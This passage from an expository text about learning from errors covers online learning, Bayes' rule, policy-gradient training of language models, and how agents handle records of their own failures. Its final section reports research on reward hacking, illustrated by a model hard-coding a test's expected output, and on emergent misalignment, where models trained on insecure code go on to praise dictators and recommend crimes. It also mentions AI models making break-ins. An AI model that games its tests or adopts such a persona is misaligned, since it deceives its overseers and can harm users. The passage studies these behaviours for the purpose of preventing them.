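With 16 advisers, the best of whom errs 5 times, the program errs at most 21 times. With 1,024 advisers and the same best one, it errs at most 36 times, so adding 1,008 poor advisers raises the limit by only 15. This limit holds regardless of why advisers err or whether the questions follow any pattern. But it depends on how often the best adviser errs. If she is wrong on 50 questions out of 100, the limit for 16 advisers is 130 errors, which is more than the number of questions and so guarantees nothing.

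Halving is also too harsh when even the best adviser errs often. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) bounds the errors of a version that reduces a wrong adviser's weight by any chosen fraction up to a half. If the best of 16 advisers errs 500 times, halving guarantees at most 1,214 errors, while a reduction of about 7% guarantees at most 1,148. Choosing the fraction in advance requires a rough estimate of how often the best adviser will err.

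### When a penalty is Bayes' rule

Many advisers give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Exponential weighting* handles these by multiplying each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss measures how bad the forecast was, and the *learning rate* η sets how severe the penalty is. A common choice is *logarithmic loss*, which is −ln p if the adviser gave probability p to what happened. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

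With this loss and a learning rate of 1, the multiplier is e^(ln p), or p, the probability the adviser gave to what happened. The new weight is therefore proportional to the old weight times p. If each adviser stands for a hypothesis and the weights are credences, this is Bayes' rule, as *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) notes. In this case, penalising hypotheses for error is the same operation as conditionalizing on the evidence.

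The doctor with the new drug, for example, thought bleeding rates of 2% and 6% equally likely, and then a patient bled. The 2% hypothesis had a loss of 3.91 and the 6% hypothesis a loss of 2.81, so their weights fell from 0.5 each to 0.01 and 0.03. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives her a credence of 0.75 in the higher rate, as before. Unlike the perceptron, she also learns from cases that go well. If the patient had not bled, both hypotheses would have had small losses, and her credence in the higher rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

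The result depends on the learning rate. With η = 2, one bleed would raise her credence in the higher rate to 0.90, as though she had counted the same patient twice. Halving a wrong adviser's weight can also be Bayesian, if we assume that one of the advisers is right two thirds of the time and the program is trying to find out which. That adviser would then be half as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one.

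The identity depends on the choice of loss. If a hospital instead penalised each hypothesis by how badly patients fared when doctors acted on it, the severity of each harm would count in its own right, which it doesn't under Bayes' rule.

Another argument for Bayes' rule doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that if someone starts with equal credences in N hypotheses and forecasts by averaging them in this way, their total logarithmic loss will never exceed the best hypothesis's by more than ln N. For the doctor's two bleeding rates, that limit is 0.69, however many patients she treats.

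### Policy gradients

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token after the text so far, and billions of weights determine these probabilities. Developers often train such models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more or less likely to do it again. *Policy gradient* methods do this by adjusting the weights directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

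change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The *gradient* is the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

For example, a policy might have two actions, one wrong and one right, and choose the wrong one with probability 0.80. Each action has a score, and the difference between the scores, here ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386, determines the probabilities. Suppose the program takes the wrong action and gets a reward of −1, with a step size of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 for the wrong action's score and −0.20 for the right one's. The negative reward reverses both signs, so the wrong action's score falls by 0.20 and the right one's rises by 0.20. The difference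 therefore falls by 0.40 to 0.986, and the probability of the wrong action falls to about 0.73.

If the program had instead taken the right action and received a reward of +1, each score would have moved by 0.80, and the probability of the wrong action would have fallen to 0.45. A single success moves the scores four times as far as a single error, but this policy errs four times as often as it succeeds, so on average errors and successes contribute equally to the change in scores. One error hardly changes a policy that is almost certain to choose wrongly. If the probability of the wrong action is 0.99, the same penalty lowers it only to 0.9898. People seem to differ, since they are more likely to correct an error they were sure of, a tendency known as the hypercorrection effect.

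Developers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average reward, to make the updates less erratic. A widely used method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them, even though it most needs to improve on that problem.

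The effect of penalising errors depends on which model made them. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) distinguishes *on-policy* training, on answers the current model has just written, from *off-policy* training, on answers from another model or an earlier version. In on-policy training, penalties stop when the model stops making an error, but a stored error can be penalised indefinitely. In the two-action example, repeatedly penalising the same stored error would keep moving the scores, in steps that grow as the error becomes less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this drives scores towards minus infinity and eventually ruins the model's output. The usual remedies, such as stopping early or keeping the model close to the one that wrote the answers, work by partly or wholly ignoring the errors.

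### One verdict for thousands of steps

When a language model is trained to solve problems, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, and REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in an attempt the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys research on this problem, known as credit assignment. Solutions to school-level maths problems are about 500 tokens long, while solutions to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000. Models that act over many turns, such as by searching the web or running programs, can produce hundreds of thousands. If such a model makes one wrong move on its third turn, then dozens of correct ones, and the attempt fails, the correct moves receive the same penalty as the wrong one.

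Giving every step the same blame can still work, because misplaced credit and blame partly cancel over many attempts. Suppose a sensible opening step appears in 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. With a suitable baseline, the credit it gets from the right answers roughly equals the blame it gets from the wrong ones, so its probability stays about the same. A careless step that appears mostly in wrong answers gets more blame than credit. But this takes many attempts, and longer attempts have more steps to sort out.

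In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers that a model produced in training. They found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and that on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They then gave the model 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems and had it continue from the correct openings of its failed attempts. On 8 problems where all 32 attempts had failed, at least one continuation succeeded. This suggests that the openings were useful, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the model continued 32 times from each opening. It could have had up to 1,024 further attempts at a problem, and some of those might have succeeded from the beginning too.

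One training method uses a second model to find the first wrong step, then rewards the steps before the error and penalises only what follows. This did better on several maths benchmarks than rewarding final answers alone, and it lets the model being trained learn from problems on which every attempt fails. The method depends on the second model finding the right step.

Finding the first wrong step is easier in a proof than in a task where the surroundings change. Zhang defines a step's credit as the average difference it makes compared with returning to the same situation, taking a specified alternative, and continuing in the same way. Researchers can measure this if they can restore the situation exactly, but a written log may not be enough. Suppose an agent has two tools, always succeeds, and chooses between them according to a condition that the log leaves out. Researchers could not tell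 from the log whether the first tool would be better or worse on average if the agent used it every time, even if they collected more logs of the same kind.

### How a gradient step differs from conditionalization

Gradient methods and Bayes' rule are related. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) describes how many gradient methods can be derived as approximations to exponential weighting. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) shows that when a program averages several hypotheses, the gradient of its logarithmic loss points from the current weights towards the Bayesian ones. A single step may still not reach them. If the doctor's credences were the output of such a program, a gradient step of size 1 after the bleed would raise her credence in the higher bleeding rate from 0.50 to 0.62, whereas conditionalization raises it to 0.75.

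How much the program's policy changes depends on a step size that somebody has to choose. In the two-action example, one penalty lowers the probability of the wrong action from 0.80 to 0.79 if the step size is 0.1, and to 0.35 if it is 5. The evidence doesn't determine which step size is right, and developers generally choose one that makes training work well.

The order of the lessons also affects the final policy. Suppose the two-action program has one error, with a reward of −1, and one success, with a reward of +1. The probability of the wrong action ends at 0.38 if the error comes first and at 0.21 if the success does. A doctor who conditionalizes on the same two cases ends with the same credence in either order.

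A gradient step can also overwrite something the program has already learned, because the same weights affect many decisions. When the perceptron corrected its error about the second patient, its total for the first patient fell from 5 to 1, though it had learned nothing new about him. In large neural networks, training on one task can badly damage performance on another, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Conditionalization can overturn an old belief only if the new evidence bears on it.

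Finally, the new weights don't record why they changed. By contrast, a doctor who conditionalizes on the bleed remains certain that it happened and can cite it as her reason. A probability of 0.73 could result from one large correction or several small ones, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether the penalty was deserved. If a hospital finds that it labelled a training case wrongly, engineers need a separate record of the data to know what to undo, and they may have to retrain a large model. The lack of a record in the weights also makes it hard to keep one part of a lesson and remove another. A language model can instead read an account of its error in its context, which leaves the weights unchanged and the reason available to anyone who reads the account.

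### Training on wrong answers only

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models from the Qwen family could learn from their errors alone. The models attempted each of 7,500 maths problems eight times per round. One version of the training used only the right answers, making them more likely, and another used only the wrong answers, making them less likely. The researchers then measured the share of new problems the models solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in many attempts.

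For the larger model, the percentages were as follows. MATH is a standard set of problems, and AIME is a much harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
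| Both, right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone worked nearly as well as training on both right and wrong answers when the model had one attempt per problem, and slightly better when it had 256. Training on right answers alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found, so over many attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME figures at 256 attempts come from only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem.

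The gradient shows how a penalty can teach a right answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.60, the right answer 0.30 and another wrong answer 0.10. A penalty of −1 on the first answer, with a step size of 1, lowers its probability to 0.44. The other answers' scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the right answer rises to 0.44 and the second wrong answer only to 0.12. The right answer is now narrowly the most likely, although the model never produced it in training. But if the right answer had started at 0.10 and the other wrong answer at 0.30, the other wrong answer would have received most of the gain. Penalties therefore work best when the model's next most likely answer is usually a good one. Training only on wrong answers still requires someone to have the right answers, to tell which ones are wrong.

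Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on Qwen models, which are good at maths, and that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on less familiar tasks. Training on wrong answers alone raised a Qwen model's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 40.8 to 68.7, close to the 71.0 it reached when trained on both right and wrong answers. But on a set of logic puzzles, training on wrong answers alone left its score at 1.5, while right answers alone raised it to 24.8 and both together to 42.6.

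Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone works only when a model is already competent at the task. The logic puzzles support this, but Wu and colleagues' maths result for a Llama model fits less well. They classed maths as unfamiliar to the model, yet its score rose from 32.5 to 36.9 with wrong answers only, slightly higher than the 35.7 it reached with right answers only. The model may have been competent enough at maths for penalties to help.

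*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models and also found that the results varied. One model improved when trained on only right or only wrong answers, but less than when trained on both. Another got worse with either kind alone. The third made no steady progress on wrong answers alone and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. When trained only on right answers, it began to guess answers without working through the steps.

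The kind of error may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A model can learn from a near miss which plausible step to avoid, whereas it was unlikely to give a random answer anyway.

Learning from errors alone is better justified when errors are easier to recognise than successes. A program that fails a test certainly has a bug, but one that passes may have a bug the test didn't cover. Popper thought scientific theories were in the same position. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. When a small Qwen model wrote programs for a set of coding contests, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 21% of those that passed. On another set of coding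 problems, 65% of those that passed were wrong. Ordinary training would have rewarded all the wrong programs that passed.

Their method penalises answers that fail and doesn't directly reward answers that pass. To guard against the damage Tang and colleagues saw, the penalty fades as an answer becomes less likely than it was in a reference copy of the model, and it is scaled by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. If none passed, the model doesn't change, because there is no sign that its other answers would be better. Across five code, logic and maths benchmarks, the small model solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. A larger model reached 52.1%, against 48.3% with GRPO, though GRPO did slightly better on the maths benchmark. One success in 16 attempts is less useful to someone who can't tell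 which attempt succeeded.

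## Language models that read their own errors

A language model's behavior can also change without any change to its weights. The model generates each token based on its *context*, which is the text so far, including its own earlier output. Many models now work as *agents*, which act over many steps by running programs or using websites. When an agent's action fails, the software around the model usually adds the action and the error message to the context and prompts the model to continue.

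This record is evidence both that the action failed, which is a reason to try something else, and that the writer of the text makes errors. Language models first learn by predicting how existing text continues, and in that text one error is often a sign of more to come.

Suppose that 90% of the writers whose sums a model learned from got 1% of them wrong, and the other 10% got 40% wrong. The model should predict that an unknown writer will get about 5% of sums wrong. After one wrong sum, the writer is probably one of the careless ones, and the chance that the next sum is wrong rises to 33%. That is a good prediction about a stranger, but when the model is the writer, it makes the prediction come true if it writes what such a writer would probably write next. By contrast, a doctor who notices that she has been making mistakes can become less confident and check her work without making more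 of them.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

*Reflexion* (2023) was an early attempt to help a model use records of its failures. After each attempt at a task, the model wrote a short summary of the result and read it before trying again. The result might be only a score or the fact that it had failed. The method raised success by 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks over 12 rounds, by 20% on questions that require combining several facts, and by as much as 11% on programming problems.

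*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that such gains could depend on someone telling the model when it was right. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the 100 fact-combining questions used to test *Reflexion*, review its answers and answer again. When they stopped GPT-4 as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds. On 1,319 school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers stopped it at right answers, and fell to 74.7% when they didn't.

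The help matters because a model that reviews its answers can spoil right ones as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 76 problems out of 100 right. If it spoils one in ten of its right answers, it loses about 8 and has to fix a third of its 24 errors to break even. A researcher who stops it at every right answer prevents this loss. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably tell whether their own reasoning was correct, and telling this is the first of the five steps of reflective error correction.

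They also compared discussion with trying again independently. When several copies of a model criticised one another's answers to the maths problems, the group reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Fresh attempts were apparently more useful than responses from models that had read and argued about earlier answers.

Models have since become better at correcting themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and let the models continue. A range of openly available models often corrected the error before reaching an answer. Some wrote that they had made a mistake, and others returned to the correct value without mentioning it. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this.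 Silver and colleagues suggest that the newer "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, amplify an existing ability.

These results are more compatible with the earlier ones than the two titles suggest. A model can notice a planted error if it clashes with the lines around it, but a finished answer that follows from a misunderstanding may contain no such clash, and asking the model to look again gives it no new information.

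### Errors in a running total

A model may also make new errors because it has read its old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

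All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in the main test, which had 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy on each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error was not counted again. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the turns went on.

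The models might have been doing worse because their context was getting longer, which often hurts performance whatever the context contains, or because the context contained their own mistakes. To separate these two likely explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured how well the model did on turn 100.

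Even when every earlier answer was right, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the researchers raised the share of wrong answers in the history. Context length was the same each time, so it could not explain this further fall, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

Larger models coped much better with long histories. Three models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was free of errors. But they were also subject to self-conditioning, and their accuracy fell steadily as the history contained more errors. One possible reason is that larger models are better at working out what kind of text they are continuing, which helps when the context contains good examples but hurts when it contains their own mistakes.

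Small losses of accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its steps are independent, it has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, that is about 69 steps, and at 95% it is about 14.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them. If so, the models avoided one harmful inference but did not show that they could learn from their mistakes.

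When the researchers told Gemma models to think step by step and gave them a history containing flawed reasoning, accuracy still fell as the errors increased. When told to check the previous total before continuing, the Gemma models improved at first, but the checks eventually filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

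Keeping a running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read another team's collection of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on a set of research questions, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough, because an agent that keeps searching the same useless pages may be affected by its earlier errors, or it may have no better strategy.

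The experiment gives only limited support to the advice in Anthropic's constitution about flaws, because a model that makes addition errors after reading incorrect sums might not lie more after reading one of its own lies.

### Repeating the call that failed

Self-conditioning is about new errors. Agents also repeat old ones, sometimes sending the same faulty command five times in a row, though an error message follows each attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, asked whether recording a failure makes a model less likely to repeat it. The measure is the *corrective gain*:

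corrective gain = log P(failed call | context before the call) − log P(failed call | context with the call and its error message)

A positive gain means the record made the failed call less likely, as agent designers intend, and a negative gain means the record made it more likely.

Gumaan tested six small models in a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. The failed calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. The gain was negative for every model. When the models chose among four calls, including the right one, their average probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after they had read that it failed. If the models had always written their most likely token, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, ranging from 43% for the smallest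 model to none for two of the others. Three of the models also tried to repair faulty computer programs, and the record of a failure again made the same faulty program more likely.

To test whether small models understand error messages, Gumaan kept the failed call in the context but replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. For the smallest model, the failed call's log probability rose by 21.7 with the neutral reply and by 23.9 with the error message. Across the six models, the presence of the call's exact wording accounted for 83% of the rise. The error message itself had little effect, making failed office calls slightly more likely and failed programs slightly less likely.

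So a model may repeat a mistake just by copying it, without inferring anything about the action or the writer. After the failure, the probability of the wrong call rose much more than that of the right call, which also rose because the two usually shared most of their wording. Most of the wrong call's rise disappeared when the context recorded the failure of a different call instead. Each further failure of the same call made another repetition more likely, so an agent that is already stuck tends to get more stuck.

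Replacing the failed call with a short description, for example that the first attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted, removed 76% of the effect across the six models. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the wording of the call rather than from the diagnosis. In tests on two of the models, neither a longer error message with a hint about the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference.

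Gumaan then let one model, with half a billion weights, attempt 24 office tasks by itself. The results depended on what it read after each failure:

| After a failed call, the model read | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
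| Nothing, because the failed step was deleted | 33% | 80% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |
| A description, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed step made repetition far more frequent. The model always chose its most likely next token, so when it read the same context again, it wrote the same call again. A model that chose its tokens with some randomness might have written a different one. Still, an agent seems to learn nothing from a failed attempt unless a record of the failure changes its context.

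None of the methods that greatly reduced repetition led the model to solve more tasks. The differences are small, since 42% is ten tasks and 33% is eight. In one task, the model sent the same faulty command to write a file five times. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the command and started attaching pieces of the error message to it. Nearly a fifth of its actions were ordinary sentences instead of commands, such as a statement that it had cancelled a meeting. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise the number of tasks solved, from ten to fourteen, but Gumaan could not say why.

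These findings come from a preprint by a single author who ran everything on one laptop. The largest of the six models had 1.7 billion weights, and the best current models are far larger. Within each family of models, the gain was less negative for the larger model. Gumaan fitted a line to the six results, and it reached zero gain at about 38 billion weights. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and he rightly declined to treat the figure as a prediction.

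### Wrong answers in larger models

Larger models can also repeat wrong answers they find in their context. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. They made it look as though the model had already answered wrongly, then had the user ask again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%, and by 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer instead. On programming problems that each model had failed at first, including five earlier wrong programs in the context lowered its success on a new attempt by an average of 36%.

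More repetition generally did more damage. On multiple-choice questions, three small models lost between 10% and 42% of their accuracy after reading one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after reading five. In a test of seven small models on hard science questions with four options, between 75% and 99% of the models' wrong choices matched the planted one after ten planted errors. About a third would have matched if the models had been guessing among the three wrong options. A model's earlier performance on a question was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted error.

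Nobody in these conversations told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. A model that finds the same answer in five of its earlier turns might reasonably treat it as the result of earlier work, as a doctor might trust a figure she had written in a chart five times. People also tend to answer consistently when they have learned nothing new, as the dispute over the invented script showed. The models seemed to give particular weight to opinions presented as their own. On controversial questions, they abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, but in 18% when it came from the user.

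Reasoning seems to protect a model from its earlier errors in some cases, as with the Qwen3 reasoning models, but these results show that we can't assume it always does. Gemini reasoned before answering, and its accuracy on the shape problems still fell. The difference may lie in the tasks. In the running total, each turn brought a new word, and the reasoning models could do the sum without looking at their old answers. In the shape problems, the model had already answered the same question it now faced, and those answers were in front of it.

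Nam and colleagues found that training small models on conversations with planted errors made them better at ignoring such errors, but not reliably better at correcting their own answers over several attempts. A model that ignores a wrong answer can do as well as if it had never seen it, but to do better than that, the model has to learn something from the error.

### Recovering from errors during a task

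Even so, agents often recover from their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and office software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help, usually in two or three steps. In the office and browser tasks, the rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

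These agents had an advantage over the models that reviewed their own maths answers because they could see the result of each action. An agent that typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, for example, would then see the wrong page. In 172 of the recoveries, the agent got back on course without visibly recognising the error.

Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps an agent with the next. They paired each error an agent had recovered from with every error that began later in the same task, which gave 613 pairs. The agents recovered from the later error in 56.8% of all pairs. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and 47.5% when they were of different types. Where both recoveries could be timed, the later one took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5%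 of different-type pairs.

The researchers read this as a sign that recovering from an error helps agents with similar errors. It may, but some errors are also easier to fix. Suppose typing errors and wrong file names are equally common, and agents recover from 80% of the typing errors and 20% of the wrong file names, but learn nothing from either. Most of their recoveries will be from typing errors, so when the next error is of the same type, it will usually be another typing error. They will recover from 68% of these same-type errors, but only 32% of errors of the other type. To show that agents had learned, the researchers would need to compare recovery rates for errors of a single type that did and did not follow a recovery.

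The 56.8% is also only slightly above the 52% for all errors, and it comes only from tasks in which the agent had already recovered at least once. So it is weak evidence that recovery in general makes later recovery more likely. It is better evidence against the view that one error in the context usually ruins everything after it. Agents completed 60% of tasks in which they recovered from every error, but 18% when they recovered from only some, about the same as when they recovered from none.

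This is compatible with self-conditioning. An agent may make more errors because it has read its earlier ones, and still fix half of them. To measure how much the earlier errors hurt its performance, researchers would have to rewrite the agents' histories, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

### Lessons kept for later tasks

An agent usually loses its context when a task ends, along with anything it learned there. Some developers therefore store written lessons and show them to the agent in later tasks. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes one such system, which draws general strategies from both successes and failures. The system can also have an agent attempt a task in several ways and compare the attempts, which makes it easier to see why their results differed. It consistently improved performance and reduced needless exploration in its developers' experiments.

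Unlike a transcript of the failure, a lesson such as "check that the form was saved before leaving the page" gives the agent an instruction to follow and leaves out the wrong actions it might copy. But someone has to decide how widely the lesson applies, because a lesson learned on one shopping site may be wrong on another that saves forms automatically.

Somebody also has to decide which attempts failed. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and judges its own results correctly 80% of the time. Then 37% of the attempts it labels as failures will be successes, and it may learn from them to avoid an action that worked. It may never discover the error, because it will no longer try that action. Duan and colleagues cite research by Xiong and others in which an agent's errors carried over into later tasks through its stored experience. A developer who finds a false lesson can at least delete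 it.

### What the record should contain

The most useful record would give the model evidence that an action failed, but as little as possible to copy. It would include what went wrong, how anyone knows, and what to try next. Where possible, the verdict should come from outside the model's own judgment, such as from a failed test or an error message. Similarly, if a patient's file contains the wrong prescription with a warning beneath it, a tired doctor may copy the prescription out again. If the file instead notes that his kidneys are failing and that he bled on the standard dose, she has the facts she needs to avoid the mistake without a wrong prescription to copy.

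Sometimes the exact wording matters. If a command failed because of one wrong digit, an agent that reads only that "a value was invalid" may not know which value to change, and could write the same digit again. The description should identify the digit without reproducing the rest of the command. If that is impractical, the software can keep the command in the context and block exact repeats, though the model may then repeat the command with a trivial change.

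The case for descriptions is still tentative. They reduced repetition in small models but did not help the agent finish its tasks, and none of these studies compared them with full transcripts in a large model that reasons before acting. Such a model might make good use of the exact command. Developers should still keep the full transcript somewhere outside the model's context, in case people need to find out what the agent did. Anthropic could search for further break-ins by its models only because it still had the transcripts.

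## Training on harmful episodes and keeping only part of the lesson

Developers can also use transcripts of a model's mistakes as training data. A single *episode*, meaning one complete attempt at a task, can teach both a skill and a bad habit. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts dates, and it passes the test by writing the expected answer into the program without sorting anything. Training on that episode may teach the model both correct Python and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in training through a shortcut the designers did not intend.

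The developer wants the model to keep the skill but lose the habit. The habit matters more than it might seem because it can spread far beyond the task where the model learned it.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. This spread from a narrow lesson to general bad conduct is called *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them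 on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly identical insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore could not explain the misalignment. One hypothesis is that the model learns from the examples what kind of agent it is. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program without a warning is probably malicious, but someone who writes them for a teacher who asked for them may be decent.

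Bayes' rule shows how quickly such an inference could strengthen. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the author it is imitating is malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to leave a hole without mentioning it. Three independent examples then raise the probability of malice to 91%. If the teacher asked for the holes, both kinds of author would supply them, so the probability stays at 1%.

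*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a general version of this idea, the *persona selection model*. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one, the helpful assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than it fits a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards that character. The model would then be generalizing from a bad act to a bad character.

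A less psychological explanation is that changing a model's weights to make it write insecure code may happen to alter its other answers too, as with the perceptron.

Research on models' internal workings gives the character hypothesis some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training in four models strengthened internal features related to deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety. Adjusting single features could raise or lower misalignment. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. In a model that had received no harmful training, Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking this pattern throughout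 harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also kept the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the method would be of little use to a developer who wanted to keep part of what the training taught.

Other results fit less well. When Nadaf trained this model on code, the security-course framing did not help. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether explanations of this kind generalise, partly because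 they depend heavily on particular training sets. The hypothesis is plausible but incomplete. If it is partly right, a developer may be able to change what the model learns from an episode by changing what it reads about that episode.

### Retention and leakage

*Retention* is how much of the wanted lesson a model keeps after selective training. *Leakage* is how much of the unwanted behaviour it still shows when nobody asks for it. For example, in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports that also included some history of the sport. They wanted the models to learn to include the history but not to be reckless. They measured retention as the share of answers to new sports questions that contained at least one sentence of history, and leakage as how dangerous the advice was, on a scale from 0 to 1.

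Neither leakage nor retention means much alone. A model that learns nothing from the episodes has no leakage but also no retention. Deleting the whole model, as a regulator might order, has the same result. Retention can also be high because the model already had the skill before training. A developer has four main ways to do better: discard the harmful episode, penalise it, relabel it, or confine what it teaches to parameters that can be removed.

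### Discarding the episode

If a developer could find all the harmful episodes and leave them out, the model would learn no bad habits from them, but it would also miss any skills that only those episodes taught. Finding them is hard because developers commonly keep the episodes that succeed, and an episode in which the model cheats well also counts as a success.

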